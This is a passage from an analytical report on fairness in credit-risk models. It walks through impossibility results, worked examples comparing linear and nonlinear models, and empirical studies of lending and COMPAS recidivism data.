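The disagreement in the table comes from a general limit on risk scores, not from a badly chosen example. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who will default have the same average score in both groups, and people who will repay have the same average score in both groups. They proved that all three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same default rate.

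The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's default rate, s₁ the average PD of its defaulters and s₀ the average PD of its repayers. If the PDs are calibrated, the group's average PD equals its default rate:

p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p

Rearranging gives s₀ = p(1 − s₁ + s₀). If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only if the bracket is zero. Then s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so every repayer has a PD of 0% and every defaulter a PD of 100%. In the example, the average PD of defaulters is 25% in group A and 34% in group B, and the average PD of repayers is 14% in group A and 22% in group B.

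A similar conflict appears once the lender has set a cut-off. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation for it while examining the dispute over COMPAS. In lending terms, it reads:

share of repayers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of defaulters refused

Here v is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, which is 40% in both groups in the example. The formula puts the share of repayers refused at 0.19 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 14%, for group A and 0.33 × 1.5 × 0.8, or 40%, for group B. If v is the same in both groups but the default rate p differs, the lender can't refuse equal shares of repayers and also equal shares of defaulters.

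Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds however the scores are computed, whether by logistic regression or a neural network. They also proved that all three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' default rates are nearly equal. Credit models, with AUCs of around 0.75, are far from perfect prediction. Changing the model can shrink some of these gaps, but it can't remove them all where default rates differ.

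### Why a better model creates winners and losers

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, set out a theory of what happens to groups when lenders adopt better prediction methods, and then applied it to US mortgages. It starts from a fact about averages. Suppose the new class of models contains the old one, as curves contain straight lines, and that the lender has plenty of data and fits both by minimising squared error. Then

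new PD = old PD + u

where u averages zero over all borrowers and is uncorrelated with the old PD. If u had a nonzero average, the lender could have improved the old model simply by shifting every PD up or down. If u were correlated with the old PD, stretching or compressing the old PDs would have improved it. A best fit leaves no such improvement available. It follows that

variance of new PDs = variance of old PDs + variance of u

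The new PDs are therefore more spread out around the same mean. Some borrowers' PDs rise and others' fall, unless the old model was already as good as the new one. The result is only approximate for logistic regression, because in that case u is uncorrelated with the log-odds, not with the PD itself.

Nothing in this lemma says which group gets the increases. Here is a case where the nonlinear model narrows the gap. Half of group A have no missed payments and half have one, while everyone in group B has two. The groups are equal in size, and the first missed payment raises the risk of default sharply but the second adds nothing:

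| Missed payments | True risk | Best straight line | Change with a nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% | −2 points |
| 1 | 12% | 8% | +4 points |
| 2 | 12% | 13% | −1 point |

The linear model gives group A an average probability of default of 5.5% and group B 13%, a gap of 7.5 points. The nonlinear model gives 6.5% and 12%, a gap of 5.5 points. The linear model's estimate keeps rising with missed payments after the actual risk levels off, which raises the average for group B, the group with more missed payments.

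### An example in which the gap widens

Now suppose the true risk of default is 0.05 + 0.02x², where x is a standardised input. Borrowers far from the average in either direction are riskier, as might happen with the number of credit accounts, where having very few or very many can be a bad sign. Groups A and B are equal in size, and x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both, but its variance is 1 in group A and 2 in group B.

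The average of x² in each group equals the variance of x in that group, so the true average risk is 7% in group A and 9% in group B. The best straight line through the data is flat, because risk rises equally on both sides of zero. A linear model therefore gives everyone a PD of 8%, as does logistic regression. A nonlinear model can fit the curve, giving average PDs of 7% for group A and 9% for group B.

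On most measures the linear model is fairer. It produces no gap in prices or approvals, because it gives everyone the same PD. But that PD is too high for group A and too low for group B. If the lender loses 60% of the balance on each default, the expected loss is 4.2% of the loan in group A and 5.4% in group B, but a lender using the linear model charges both groups for 4.8%. Group A therefore pays 60 cents too much per $100 borrowed, and group B pays 60 cents too little.

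Most members of group B would get a lower PD from the nonlinear model, even though it raises the group's average. The nonlinear PD is below 8% for anyone with x between about −1.22 and 1.22, a range that includes 78% of group A and 61% of group B. Within group B, PDs fall to an average of 5.9% for that 61% and rise to an average of 13.9% for the other 39%. Under the linear model, the safer borrowers in both groups had been subsidising the riskier ones, and group B had proportionally more of the riskier ones.

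So the linear model's equality is a by-product of miscalibration, and it doesn't help low-risk people in group B. Someone who cares mainly about how much credit group B receives overall could still prefer that model. This preference would be a judgement about how to share the cost of risk, and a lender could act on it more precisely by deliberately setting prices than by using a model that can't rank anyone.

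The size of the gap under the nonlinear model also depends on the cut-off:

| Highest PD the lender accepts | Group A approved | Group B approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 68% | 52% | 0.76 |
| 8% | 78% | 61% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 89% | 74% | 0.83 |

The linear model would approve everyone at a 10% cut-off and nobody at 7%. At 10%, moving to the nonlinear model reduces the default rate among approved borrowers from 8% to 6.3%, but it also lowers the adverse impact ratio from 1 to 0.83, which is still above the 0.8 threshold. With an 8% cut-off, the nonlinear model's ratio falls just below 0.8.

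### Flexibility and triangulation

Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways a better model can change the gap between groups, through flexibility and through triangulation. Flexibility is the model's ability to fit the true shape of the relation between permitted inputs and default. It is the cause in the example above, where group membership makes no difference to anyone's risk once x is known. Triangulation is the recovery of a forbidden attribute, such as race, from combinations of permitted inputs.

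Suppose that the same x has no bearing on default, and that everyone in group A has a risk of 7% and everyone in group B a risk of 9%, perhaps because of differences in family wealth that the lender's data do not include. A linear model again gives everyone a PD of 8%, since x has the same average in both groups. A nonlinear model gives higher PDs to people with extreme values of x, who default slightly more often because they are more likely to belong to group B. Someone with x = 0 has a 41% chance of being in group B and gets a PD of 7.8%, while someone with x = 3 has an 87% chance and gets 8.7%. A member of group A with x = 3 pays more because they resemble group B, although their true risk is 7%.

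A model that combines several inputs can infer a person's group exactly. Suppose people in group B have exactly one of two traits, people in group A have both or neither, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither trait alone helps predict a person's group, so a linear model without interactions cannot use them to infer it, but a nonlinear model can infer it perfectly.

Removing race from the inputs therefore prevents neither flexibility nor triangulation. Flexibility does not depend on having race as an input, and triangulation recovers some of race's predictive value from the other inputs. Hardt and colleagues call ignoring protected attributes "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other inputs often encode the same information. Linear models can also use this information. If the average of x differed between the groups, logistic regression could put weight on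 x merely because x is a proxy for group membership. Nonlinear models can use more proxies, including group differences in the spread of inputs and in their combinations.

Many people would accept a gap that comes from measuring risk more accurately but object to one that comes from guessing race, so it matters which is at work. In the example, an analyst who knew everyone's group could find out by checking whether x still predicts default within each group, but that check won't always be enough. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary worlds with the same joint distribution of score, group and repayment. In one, the best score adds group membership to another input. In the other, the best score is a single input, such as income, and group membership has no effect once income is known. No test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish these worlds, and data on the inputs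 don't help much either without an assumption about what causes what.

### The argument that simple models create inequity

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that simple models are worse for disadvantaged groups, the opposite of what the two-variance example seems to suggest for group B. They consider an institution that ranks applicants by a true quality f, which in lending would be the chance of repayment, and approves them from the top down. They judge a ranking by its efficiency, the average f of the approved applicants, and by its equity, the share of approved applicants who come from the disadvantaged group.

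They make two main assumptions. The first is that f depends only on the inputs, so people with the same inputs have the same f whatever their group. The second is that, for any two combinations of inputs, the one with the higher f has a higher ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people. They also assume that no two different sets of people have exactly the same average f by coincidence.

A simple model, in their sense, sorts people into cells by fixing some inputs and ignoring the others, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average. Short decision trees do this, and so does a model that drops inputs. The following table satisfies their assumptions, with group B as the disadvantaged group:

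| Steady job | Savings | Chance of repaying | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98% | 400 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 90% | 300 | 200 |
| No | Yes | 85% | 200 | 300 |
| No | No | 70% | 100 | 400 |

Suppose the lender looks only at jobs. The 1,000 people with steady jobs repay 94% of the time, and 30% of them belong to group B. A lender with money for 100 loans would have to draw lots among them. If it also looked at savings, it could instead approve the 100 members of group B who have both a job and savings, and who repay 98% of the time. This raises both efficiency and equity, and putting these 100 people first never makes either worse, however many loans the lender makes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that every simple model can be improved in this way, because ignoring an input such as savings denies the strongest applicants in the disadvantaged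 group a way to show their strength.

Their second theorem concerns models that ignore group membership and lump together people with different values of f. Among people with steady jobs, members of group A repay 94.6% of the time and members of group B 92.7%, because more of group A have savings. A lender that knows only about jobs can therefore raise its repayment rate by ranking group A first, at group B's expense. If the lender also knew about savings, group membership would not help it predict repayment. Leaving out savings gives the lender a reason to use group membership. Where the law forbids that, the omission increases what a model can gain from triangulation.

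This may be only weak support for switching from logistic regression to a nonlinear model, because the improved ranking in the example uses group membership. It puts savers from group B ahead of savers from group A with identical inputs. US lenders generally can't use race or sex this way, but they can use both inputs and ignore the group. With 500 loans to make, the lender would then approve all 500 people who have both a job and savings, of whom 100 belong to group B. Using the jobs-only model and drawing lots to choose among tied applicants, the lender would have approved about 150 from group B.

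Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same effect in their own example. At one approval rate, ranking people by their true quality, f, gives the disadvantaged group, B, a smaller share of approvals than the simple model does. Their assumption about disadvantage guarantees that an accurate ranking that ignores groups will do badly on equity, because it approves people with the highest f first and group B is assumed to be rarest among them. No other ranking that ignores groups can approve fewer members of group B at any approval rate. The first theorem therefore shows only that a complex model *can* be better on both accuracy and equity, not that an ordinary accurate model will be.

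Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that logistic regression is not "simple" in the sense their proofs require. A linear model can give every combination of inputs a different score, so it need not put people into cells. People who share a linear score also need not have an average f equal to that score, whereas the proofs require every cell to carry its true average. They leave the extension to linear models as an open question.

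The theorems apply to some linear models. If x takes a finite number of values, they apply to the flat line in the two-variance example, because it puts everyone into a single cell with the correct average of 8%. Adding group membership would make that model more accurate but would not improve the accuracy of the correct nonlinear model, as the second theorem implies. Heavily binned scorecards nearly meet the conditions if many people share each score and each score matches the actual default rate. But the usual fault of a linear model is that it ranks people in the wrong order, which the theorems don't cover.

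The assumption about disadvantage also requires more than a lower average f. In a counterexample from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, the advantaged group has a slightly higher average f, 0.182 against 0.174. Yet the disadvantaged group has the higher average both among people with a favourable value of the first input (0.825 against 0.72) and among the rest (0.05 against 0.047). A model using only the first input would then become both more accurate and more equitable if it also used group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan do not know how far the assumption can be weakened before their results fail.

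### When one group's data are noisier

The examples so far assume that the inputs measure risk equally well in every group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that a widely used US credit score is a noisier predictor of default for groups that lenders have traditionally under-served. They traced this mainly to sparse credit records, known as thin files, and concluded that better prediction technology can't fix it.

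Suppose that half of each group has a true default risk of 4% and the other half 16%. Members of group A have long credit histories, which always correctly identify a borrower as low-risk or high-risk. Members of group B have thin files, which do so only three times out of four. A member of group B whose file looks good therefore has a risk of 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 16%, or 7%, and one whose file looks bad has a risk of 13%. No model using only these files, whether a weighted sum or a neural network, can pick out the low-risk members of group B and give them their true PD of 4%. Group B's PDs are therefore closer to the 10% average than group A's.

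A change of model still affects the group, even though it can't remove the noise. Let both models use two inputs, whether the file looks good and whether it is thin:

| File | Linear model, PD | Nonlinear model, PD |
|---|---|---|
| Long, looks good | 5.5% | 4% |
| Thin, looks good | 5.5% | 7% |
| Thin, looks bad | 14.5% | 13% |
| Long, looks bad | 14.5% | 16% |

The linear model puts no weight on thinness, because thin files raise the risk of people who look good by as much as they lower the risk of people who look bad. A model can use thinness only through an interaction with how good the applicant otherwise looks. If a cautious lender sets its cut-off at 6%, the linear model leads it to approve half of each group. The better, nonlinear model leads it to approve half of group A and nobody in group B, the group with thin files. If a lender with a higher tolerance for risk sets its cut-off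 at 14%, the linear model again produces equal approval rates, but the nonlinear model leads it to approve everybody in group B and only half of group A.

Better data would help the low-risk members of group B at either cut-off. Hardt and colleagues argue that lenders have little reason to collect such data when they can refuse the people they can't assess, and that requiring equal opportunity would give them a reason. The lender would then have to approve the same share of repayers in both groups, and would itself bear the losses from being unable to tell who in group B will repay.

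## What lending data show about group gaps

Studies comparing linear and nonlinear models on real loans disagree about whether switching to a nonlinear model narrows or widens demographic gaps. On US mortgages, a random forest slightly narrowed the approval gap but widened the interest-rate gap. On US consumer credit, boosted trees narrowed the approval gap at a strict cut-off but barely changed it at a loose one. A study of a Southern European lender reports wider approval gaps for both boosted trees and a neural network, but some of its figures contradict each other. Several other studies cited in this debate never compare the two kinds of model on the same inputs, though some help explain the disagreement.

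### US mortgages: approvals and interest rates

Fuster and colleagues tested their theory on nearly 10 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They predicted default with logistic regression and with a random forest, using the same inputs, and compared each borrower's two PDs. In a later summary, they report that the random forest gave a lower PD than logistic regression to about 65% of White and Asian borrowers, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Since most borrowers' PDs fell but the average PD hardly changed, the increases, which were more common among Black and Hispanic borrowers, must have been larger on average than the decreases.

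To see how moving to the random forest would affect lending, they put the default probabilities into a simple model of the mortgage market that determines who gets a loan and at what interest rate. In the model, the move slightly narrowed the difference in approval rates between racial groups, but it widened the difference in interest rates between groups and spread out the rates within each group.

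A small example shows how approvals and prices can move in opposite directions. Suppose lenders refuse anyone with a PD above 20%, and everyone in group A has a PD of 5% under both models. Group B has three members:

| Member of group B | PD, logistic regression | PD, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 7% |
| Second | 10% | 17% |
| Third | 22% | 18% |

The average PD in group B is 14% under both models. With logistic regression, lenders approve two of the three applicants, with an average PD of 10% between them. With the random forest, they approve all three, with an average PD of 14%. The approval gap disappears, but the gap in the average PD of approved borrowers, which drives the gap in interest rates, grows from 5 percentage points to 9. Some of that growth comes from the third applicant, who had no loan under logistic regression and so paid no interest. The rest comes from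 the second applicant, who now pays more for the same loan.

Fuster and colleagues estimate that pure triangulation, in which the model infers a borrower's race from other data, accounts for at most 30% of the random forest's gain in accuracy. They attribute the changes in interest rates mainly to the model's flexibility in predicting default. Most of the increase in the gap would therefore probably remain even if a regulator could prevent triangulation.

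The interest rates come from the market model, and no lender charged them. The loans also date from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when US lenders were unusually strict, so the borrowers in the data had passed demanding checks.

### A lender in Southern Europe

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) compares three models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. The author trained every model on the same 80% of the records and tested it on the other 4,000. The data include 38 predictors, among them income, credit score, logins to the lender's app and the result of a financial-literacy quiz.

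| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Difference in the share of repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 | −16.5 points |
| Boosted trees | 0.783 | 0.61 | −19.3 points |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | −20.5 points |

At face value, every gain in accuracy came with a wider gap. Even logistic regression fell well below the 0.8 threshold, so the lender would have had a problem without using a neural network.

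The data do not record ethnicity, so the author assigned 22.8% of applicants to a disadvantaged group based on a surname-origin classifier and the type of neighbourhood they lived in. Mistakes in this kind of proxy usually make a gap look smaller, because they mix the groups together. But a proxy based partly on neighbourhood may reflect differences between rich and poor areas that have little to do with ethnicity. The results therefore describe the proxy group, and the gap between ethnic groups could be larger or smaller.

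The test set contains only about 900 members of this group. At the reported approval rates, a ratio of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is as large as the change in the ratio from logistic regression to boosted trees. Comparisons between models are more precise than this standard error suggests, because every model was tested on the same people, but the study reports no margins of error for the gaps.

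A more serious problem is that the study's approval rates seem inconsistent with its other figures. For logistic regression, the study lists approval rates of 11.4% in the disadvantaged group and 17.1% among everyone else. It also reports that the model approved 53% of the repayers in the disadvantaged group and 69% of the other repayers. Since about 85% of all applicants repaid, approving that many repayers would almost certainly mean approving at least a third of each group.

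The two rates average 15.8% across all applicants, which is close to the default rate. They may really be the shares of applicants the model predicted would default. If so, the model predicted fewer defaults in the disadvantaged group, and the approval gap favors that group.

Other figures in the study are also inconsistent with its claims. It describes logistic regression's Brier score of 0.162 as good calibration, but giving every applicant a default probability of 15.2% would score 0.129, which is better. The list of coefficients includes group membership as an input, although the study reports that no model used it. Until the author explains these figures, the study is weak evidence that neural networks widen group gaps.

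### US consumer credit at three cut-offs

Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, provide better evidence on approvals. They work for FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, and JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported the publication. They used credit-bureau records and bank-account data for people who opened new credit accounts in 2018 and 2019, and predicted default over the next 12 months. The logistic regression was a strong baseline because they selected its inputs and transformed them by hand where the relationship was not linear. XGBoost received every eligible input, so the two models used the same records but not exactly the same variables.

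On credit-bureau data alone, XGBoost raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.883. Zhao and Cochran then simulated lenders that approve everyone below a given PD, and weighted the results to resemble new credit accounts nationally. The ratios in this table follow from their approval rates:

| Highest PD accepted | Black and Hispanic / White approvals, logistic regression | Ratio | Black and Hispanic / White approvals, XGBoost | Ratio |
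|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 56.7% / 69.0% | 0.822 | 60.2% / 71.5% | 0.842 |
| 5% | 68.6% / 78.2% | 0.877 | 70.1% / 79.3% | 0.885 |
| 7% | 76.4% / 83.8% | 0.912 | 76.3% / 84.0% | 0.908 |

XGBoost narrowed the approval gap slightly at the strict cut-off and widened it negligibly at the loose one. At the 7% cut-off, the share of Black and Hispanic defaulters who got a loan fell from 30% with logistic regression to 23% with XGBoost, while the group's total approvals hardly changed. XGBoost must therefore have approved some repayers in the group whom logistic regression would have refused.

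Past delinquencies explain much of the increase in approvals at the 3% cut-off. Among people with a recent serious delinquency, bankruptcy or similar event, XGBoost raised approvals from 8.5% to 13.1%. Approvals rose from 48% to 55% among people whose problems were older and stayed at 91% among people with no such record. About 43% of the Black and Hispanic borrowers in the sample had such a problem on file, compared with 29% of the White borrowers. If approvals within each of these categories had changed equally for both groups, they would have risen by about 2.5 points overall for Black and Hispanic borrowers and 1.7 points for White borrowers. The actual increases were 3.5 and 2.5 points.

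In this case, the nonlinear model helped the group with more blemished records because it was better at identifying which of those borrowers had recovered. Greater flexibility had the opposite effect in the mortgage study.

### Borrowers with thin or blemished files

*Credit Scores* (2024) also reports results that favour nonlinear models. It compares a widely used US credit score with a combination of a neural network and boosted trees, using credit files for a panel of 1 million households. Both predict whether a person will fall 90 days behind on any debt within two years. The researchers tested the combined model on data from two years after the training period, which is harder than the usual random split. The model's AUC averaged about 0.91, against 0.85 for the credit score, and it gave better rankings to young people, people on low incomes and, in most cases, minority borrowers.

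The researchers think the credit score penalises short histories too heavily. The length of a credit history explains 15% of the variation in the score but only 8% in their model's ranking. Young and minority borrowers often have short histories, so they benefit when history length counts for less.

This is not a clean test of linear against nonlinear models, because the score's formula is secret and its designers may have faced constraints that the researchers did not. A logistic regression refitted to the same 79 inputs might also have put less weight on the length of the credit history. The results cover only rankings, so they don't show what would happen to interest rates, where the random forest did the most harm in the mortgage study.

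Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using credit records for 50 million people. The AUC of the credit score they examined was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. They then built their own models from hundreds of inputs, using logistic regression and more advanced methods. With both kinds of model, fitting a separate model to each group or giving the disadvantaged groups more weight in training hardly reduced the difference in accuracy. Sparse files, past defaults and a narrow range of accounts explained about half of the difference.

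These two studies disagree on whether nonlinear models can make up for poor data. Zhao and Cochran's results tend to support the view that they can. In their data, XGBoost improved the AUC from 0.846 to 0.871 for Black and Hispanic borrowers and from 0.870 to 0.885 for White borrowers, which cut the gap in AUC between the groups by about 40%. But their sample included only about 2,000 people without a conventional credit score, so it provides little evidence about people with the least credit history.

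### Profits from loans to different groups

An approval ratio cannot show whether a lender treats equally risky people alike, because the groups may differ in risk. Default rates among approved borrowers cannot show it either. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a probability of default (PD) below 10%, and most approved members of one group have PDs near 2% while most in another have PDs near 8%. Approved borrowers in the second group will default more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

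In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender prices every loan correctly for its risk, loans to each group should earn about the same return. A group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk. The researchers examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019, and estimated each borrower's race and gender from their name and address.

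Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, and loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore got cheap loans, and women paid too much. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so its attitude to risk does not explain the pattern.

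The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the same inputs, without race or gender. The model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender as inputs removed both errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, which is within the margin of error. With these inputs, the approval rate for Black applicants fell by 3 percentage points and their average interest rate rose by 0.8 points. US law forbids lenders to use such a model.

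This audit does not compare model classes, so it cannot show whether logistic regression would have done better. It does show that a flexible model with a lender's full set of inputs may not fully recover race from them. If XGBoost had done so, adding race would have changed nothing. The audit also shows that two models with nearly the same AUC can treat a group quite differently, which is a reason to measure gaps directly rather than infer them from accuracy.

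### A study of refusals in New York

In *Shapley values and fairness*, Giudici and Neelakantan compare logistic regression with a random forest on 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017, which they call personal lending decisions. Their models predict whether the lender refused an application, not whether a borrower defaulted, and race is one of the inputs.

They used Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each model relied on race. Race's share was 34% in logistic regression and 3% in the random forest. When they trained the models only on loans above the median size, its share rose to 43% in logistic regression and 91% in the random forest. They conclude that the random forest looks fair overall but is biased for large loans.

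A share of attribution measures how the method divides a model's predictions among the inputs, not how much outcomes differ between groups. Race can have a large share even when none of the inputs matters much. The correlations in the paper imply that lenders refused between 9% and 10% of Black applicants and just under 6% of White ones, an approval ratio of about 0.96. Giudici and Neelakantan do not report how many people of each race either model would refuse, so their results cannot show whether switching models would widen the gap.

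### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In the mortgage study, the random forest appears to help minority borrowers slightly if judged only by approvals, but to hurt them if judged only by interest rates. *Credit Scores* deals only with rankings. The profit test that Coots and colleagues used works only for prices, because a lender could reject half of a group's applicants at random and still earn the usual return on loans to the rest.

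The effect of a nonlinear model on a group also depends on the cut-off. In the earlier thin-file example, the nonlinear model hurt group B at a strict cut-off and helped it at a loose one, but the opposite can also occur. Suppose a linear model gives everyone in group A a PD of 4% and everyone in group B a PD of 8%. A nonlinear model splits group A into halves with PDs of 2% and 6%, and group B into halves with PDs of 4% and 12%. With a 6% cut-off, a lender approves nobody in group B using the linear model and half of the group using the nonlinear one. With a 10% cut-off, it approves everybody in group B using the linear model and half using the nonlinear one. It approves all of group A in every case. Switching to the nonlinear model therefore raises the adverse impact ratio from 0 to 0.5 at the 6% cut-off and lowers it from 1 to 0.5 at the 10% cut-off. Real populations don't divide this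 neatly, but the small reversal in Zhao and Cochran's figures between 3% and 7% is in the same direction.

The models also had different inputs. Records of app logins, online shopping and quiz results give a nonlinear model more possible proxies for group membership than a credit-bureau file does. The baselines differed too. In the Southern European data, the neural network's AUC was 0.058 higher than that of logistic regression, about three times the gain that Zhao and Cochran found over their carefully built baseline. A larger gain generally means that more people's PDs moved, so the gap between groups can change more in either direction. Nobody has varied the inputs and the baseline separately to measure how much each contributes.

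Finally, nearly all of these studies use data only from loans that lenders had chosen to make. Suppose 100 people with recent missed payments apply, and 30 of them would default. A loan officer interviews them and turns down 60, including 24 of the future defaulters. Of the 40 who get loans, 6 default, so the recorded default rate is 15%, although the risk among all applicants is 30%.

A flexible model can learn that low rate for this specific type of person, whereas a linear model partly averages it out. If the type is more common in one group, the flexible model will seem to narrow the gap. A lender that relied on the model without the interviews would then lose money. This could explain some of Zhao and Cochran's result, because the people who gained most from XGBoost had blemished records but had still persuaded a lender to open an account. Weighting the sample to match new accounts nationally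 does not correct for this, because those accounts were also approved.

Blattner and Nelson did more than the others to address this problem, by checking whether people whose mortgage applications failed repaid other debts, such as car loans. The Southern European file may have the usual weakness of covering only people who received loans. Its author describes the records as applications but gives each one a repayment outcome, which an application has only if it led to a loan.

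### Mitigation compared with a change of model

A lender can also reduce a gap deliberately, whichever kind of model it uses. The Southern European study tried three methods, one for each model.

Reweighing changes how much each past loan counts in training, so that default looks equally common in every group. In the earlier example of two equal groups, 16% of group A and 25% of group B would default, or 20.5% overall. The weight for each kind of borrower is the overall rate divided by the group's own rate:

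| Past borrower | Weight |
|---|---|
| Group A, defaulted | 20.5 / 16 = 1.28 |
| Group A, repaid | 79.5 / 84 = 0.95 |
| Group B, defaulted | 20.5 / 25 = 0.82 |
| Group B, repaid | 79.5 / 75 = 1.06 |

With these weights both groups appear to default 20.5% of the time, so using other inputs as proxies for the group doesn't improve the model's fit. The lender needs group data to train the model but not to score new applicants. If group B really does default more often, reweighing worsens calibration by making PDs too low for group B and too high for group A. This matters more to a lender that sets interest rates than to one that only approves or refuses.

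Adversarial debiasing trains a second model alongside the first to predict each person's group from the first model's internal calculations, and it penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct. The reject-option method leaves the model unchanged and alters decisions near the cut-off, approving borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group and refusing borderline applicants from the other. Because this method uses group membership to decide individual cases, a US lender that applied it by race would risk what Coots and colleagues describe as disparate treatment, an intentional decision based on a protected characteristic.

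The next table compares these methods with changing the model and changing the data. The US rows compare Black and Hispanic borrowers with White borrowers.

| Change | Data | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression to XGBoost, 3% cut-off | US consumer credit | 0.865 to 0.883 | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Logistic regression to XGBoost, 7% cut-off | US consumer credit | 0.865 to 0.883 | 0.91 to 0.91 |
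| Bank-account data added to logistic regression, 3% cut-off | US consumer credit | 0.865 to 0.868 | 0.82 to 0.81 |
| Logistic regression to neural network | Southern European lender | 0.734 to 0.792 | 0.67 to 0.58 |
| Reweighing, logistic regression | Southern European lender | 0.734 to 0.723 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Adversarial debiasing, boosted trees | Southern European lender | 0.783 to 0.765 | 0.61 to 0.84 |
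| Reject option, neural network | Southern European lender | 0.792 to 0.774 | 0.58 to 0.81 |

Each mitigation method changed the ratio at least twice as much as switching from logistic regression to a neural network did. The debiased boosted trees also had a higher AUC and a higher ratio than ordinary logistic regression. If these figures hold up, keeping a linear model does little to narrow a lender's approval gap, and the lender would do better to choose the more accurate model and then correct it. The doubts about the study's approval rates also apply here, so another lender should test this on its own data before relying on it.

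The ratio between two groups' approval rates can improve mainly because lenders refuse more people in the reference group. The study's reported ratios and differences imply that reweighing cut that group's approval rate from about 17% to 14% and raised the disadvantaged group's by only about half a percentage point. Adversarial debiasing split the change more evenly, lowering the reference group's rate by about 2 points and raising the disadvantaged group's by about 2.

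In *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2024) tested six bias-mitigation methods on five public datasets. The methods included altering the inputs so that the groups look more alike, building fairness constraints into training, and adjusting finished predictions to equalise error rates. The researchers concluded that such methods balance accuracy and fairness better than ordinary models do.

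However, some of their data are a poor guide to lending. They measured fairness by sex on German Credit, which does not record sex reliably. Another dataset, of 690 card applications, labels each person by whether the bank approved them, so a model can only learn to reproduce the bank's decisions. Their overall conclusion agrees with the Southern European results, but these datasets are weak evidence of how large the effect would be at a working lender.

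### What new data change

Zhao and Cochran tested whether bank-account records would widen access to credit. These records show money coming in and going out, which a credit-bureau file does not. Adding them had almost no effect on the racial gap in approvals. At the 3% cut-off, the ratio of Black and Hispanic to White approvals fell from 0.822 to 0.815 with logistic regression and rose from 0.842 to 0.845 with XGBoost.

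The new data widened the gap in approval rates between income groups. With logistic regression and a 3% cut-off, approvals of low- and moderate-income borrowers fell from 40.3% to 38.5%, while approvals of better-off borrowers rose from 69.9% to 70.8%. The ratio of the two rates fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Without the new data, switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised the ratio from 0.58 to 0.59. The new data probably widened the gap because bank records show low income directly, which the credit-bureau file did not. The lender also approved a smaller share of the low-income defaulters, so some of the people it newly refused avoided a debt they could not repay.

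Blattner and Nelson simulated a mortgage market in which credit scores were equally precise for every group and everyone's true risk stayed the same. The gap in approval rates between groups fell by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had wrongly refused, given their actual risk. This effect is larger than that of any change of model in the US approval data, but it is an estimate for perfectly equal precision, and nobody has yet collected the data needed to achieve that.

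Bank records might help lenders assess people with hardly any credit history. Zhao and Cochran estimate that 18 million to 40 million US adults without a robust credit history have enough bank-account activity for a lender to assess them. Their sample contained too few such people to measure the benefit.

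## What recidivism data show

Researchers usually turn to criminal-justice data for a second test of claims about credit models. Predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again is statistically much like predicting default, because both use a person's past to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The records often include race, which most credit files lack, and those for Broward County, Florida, are public. On these data and others like them, nonlinear models have usually been only slightly more accurate than linear ones, if at all. The gaps between groups have depended more on the inputs and on how often each group reoffends than on the class of model. This finding about group gaps carries over to lending better than the finding about accuracy.

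### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will be arrested again within two years. Its counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
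| Scored below 5, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

The second row is the false positive rate, which corresponds in lending to the share of repayers whom the lender refuses. ProPublica took the second and third rows as evidence of racial bias. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected that conclusion, and the last row supports its side, because a high score meant about the same chance of arrest for both groups. Chouldechova also found the scores well calibrated by race. (Barenstein's correction of the file lowers the first and last rows but leaves the false positive rates alone.)

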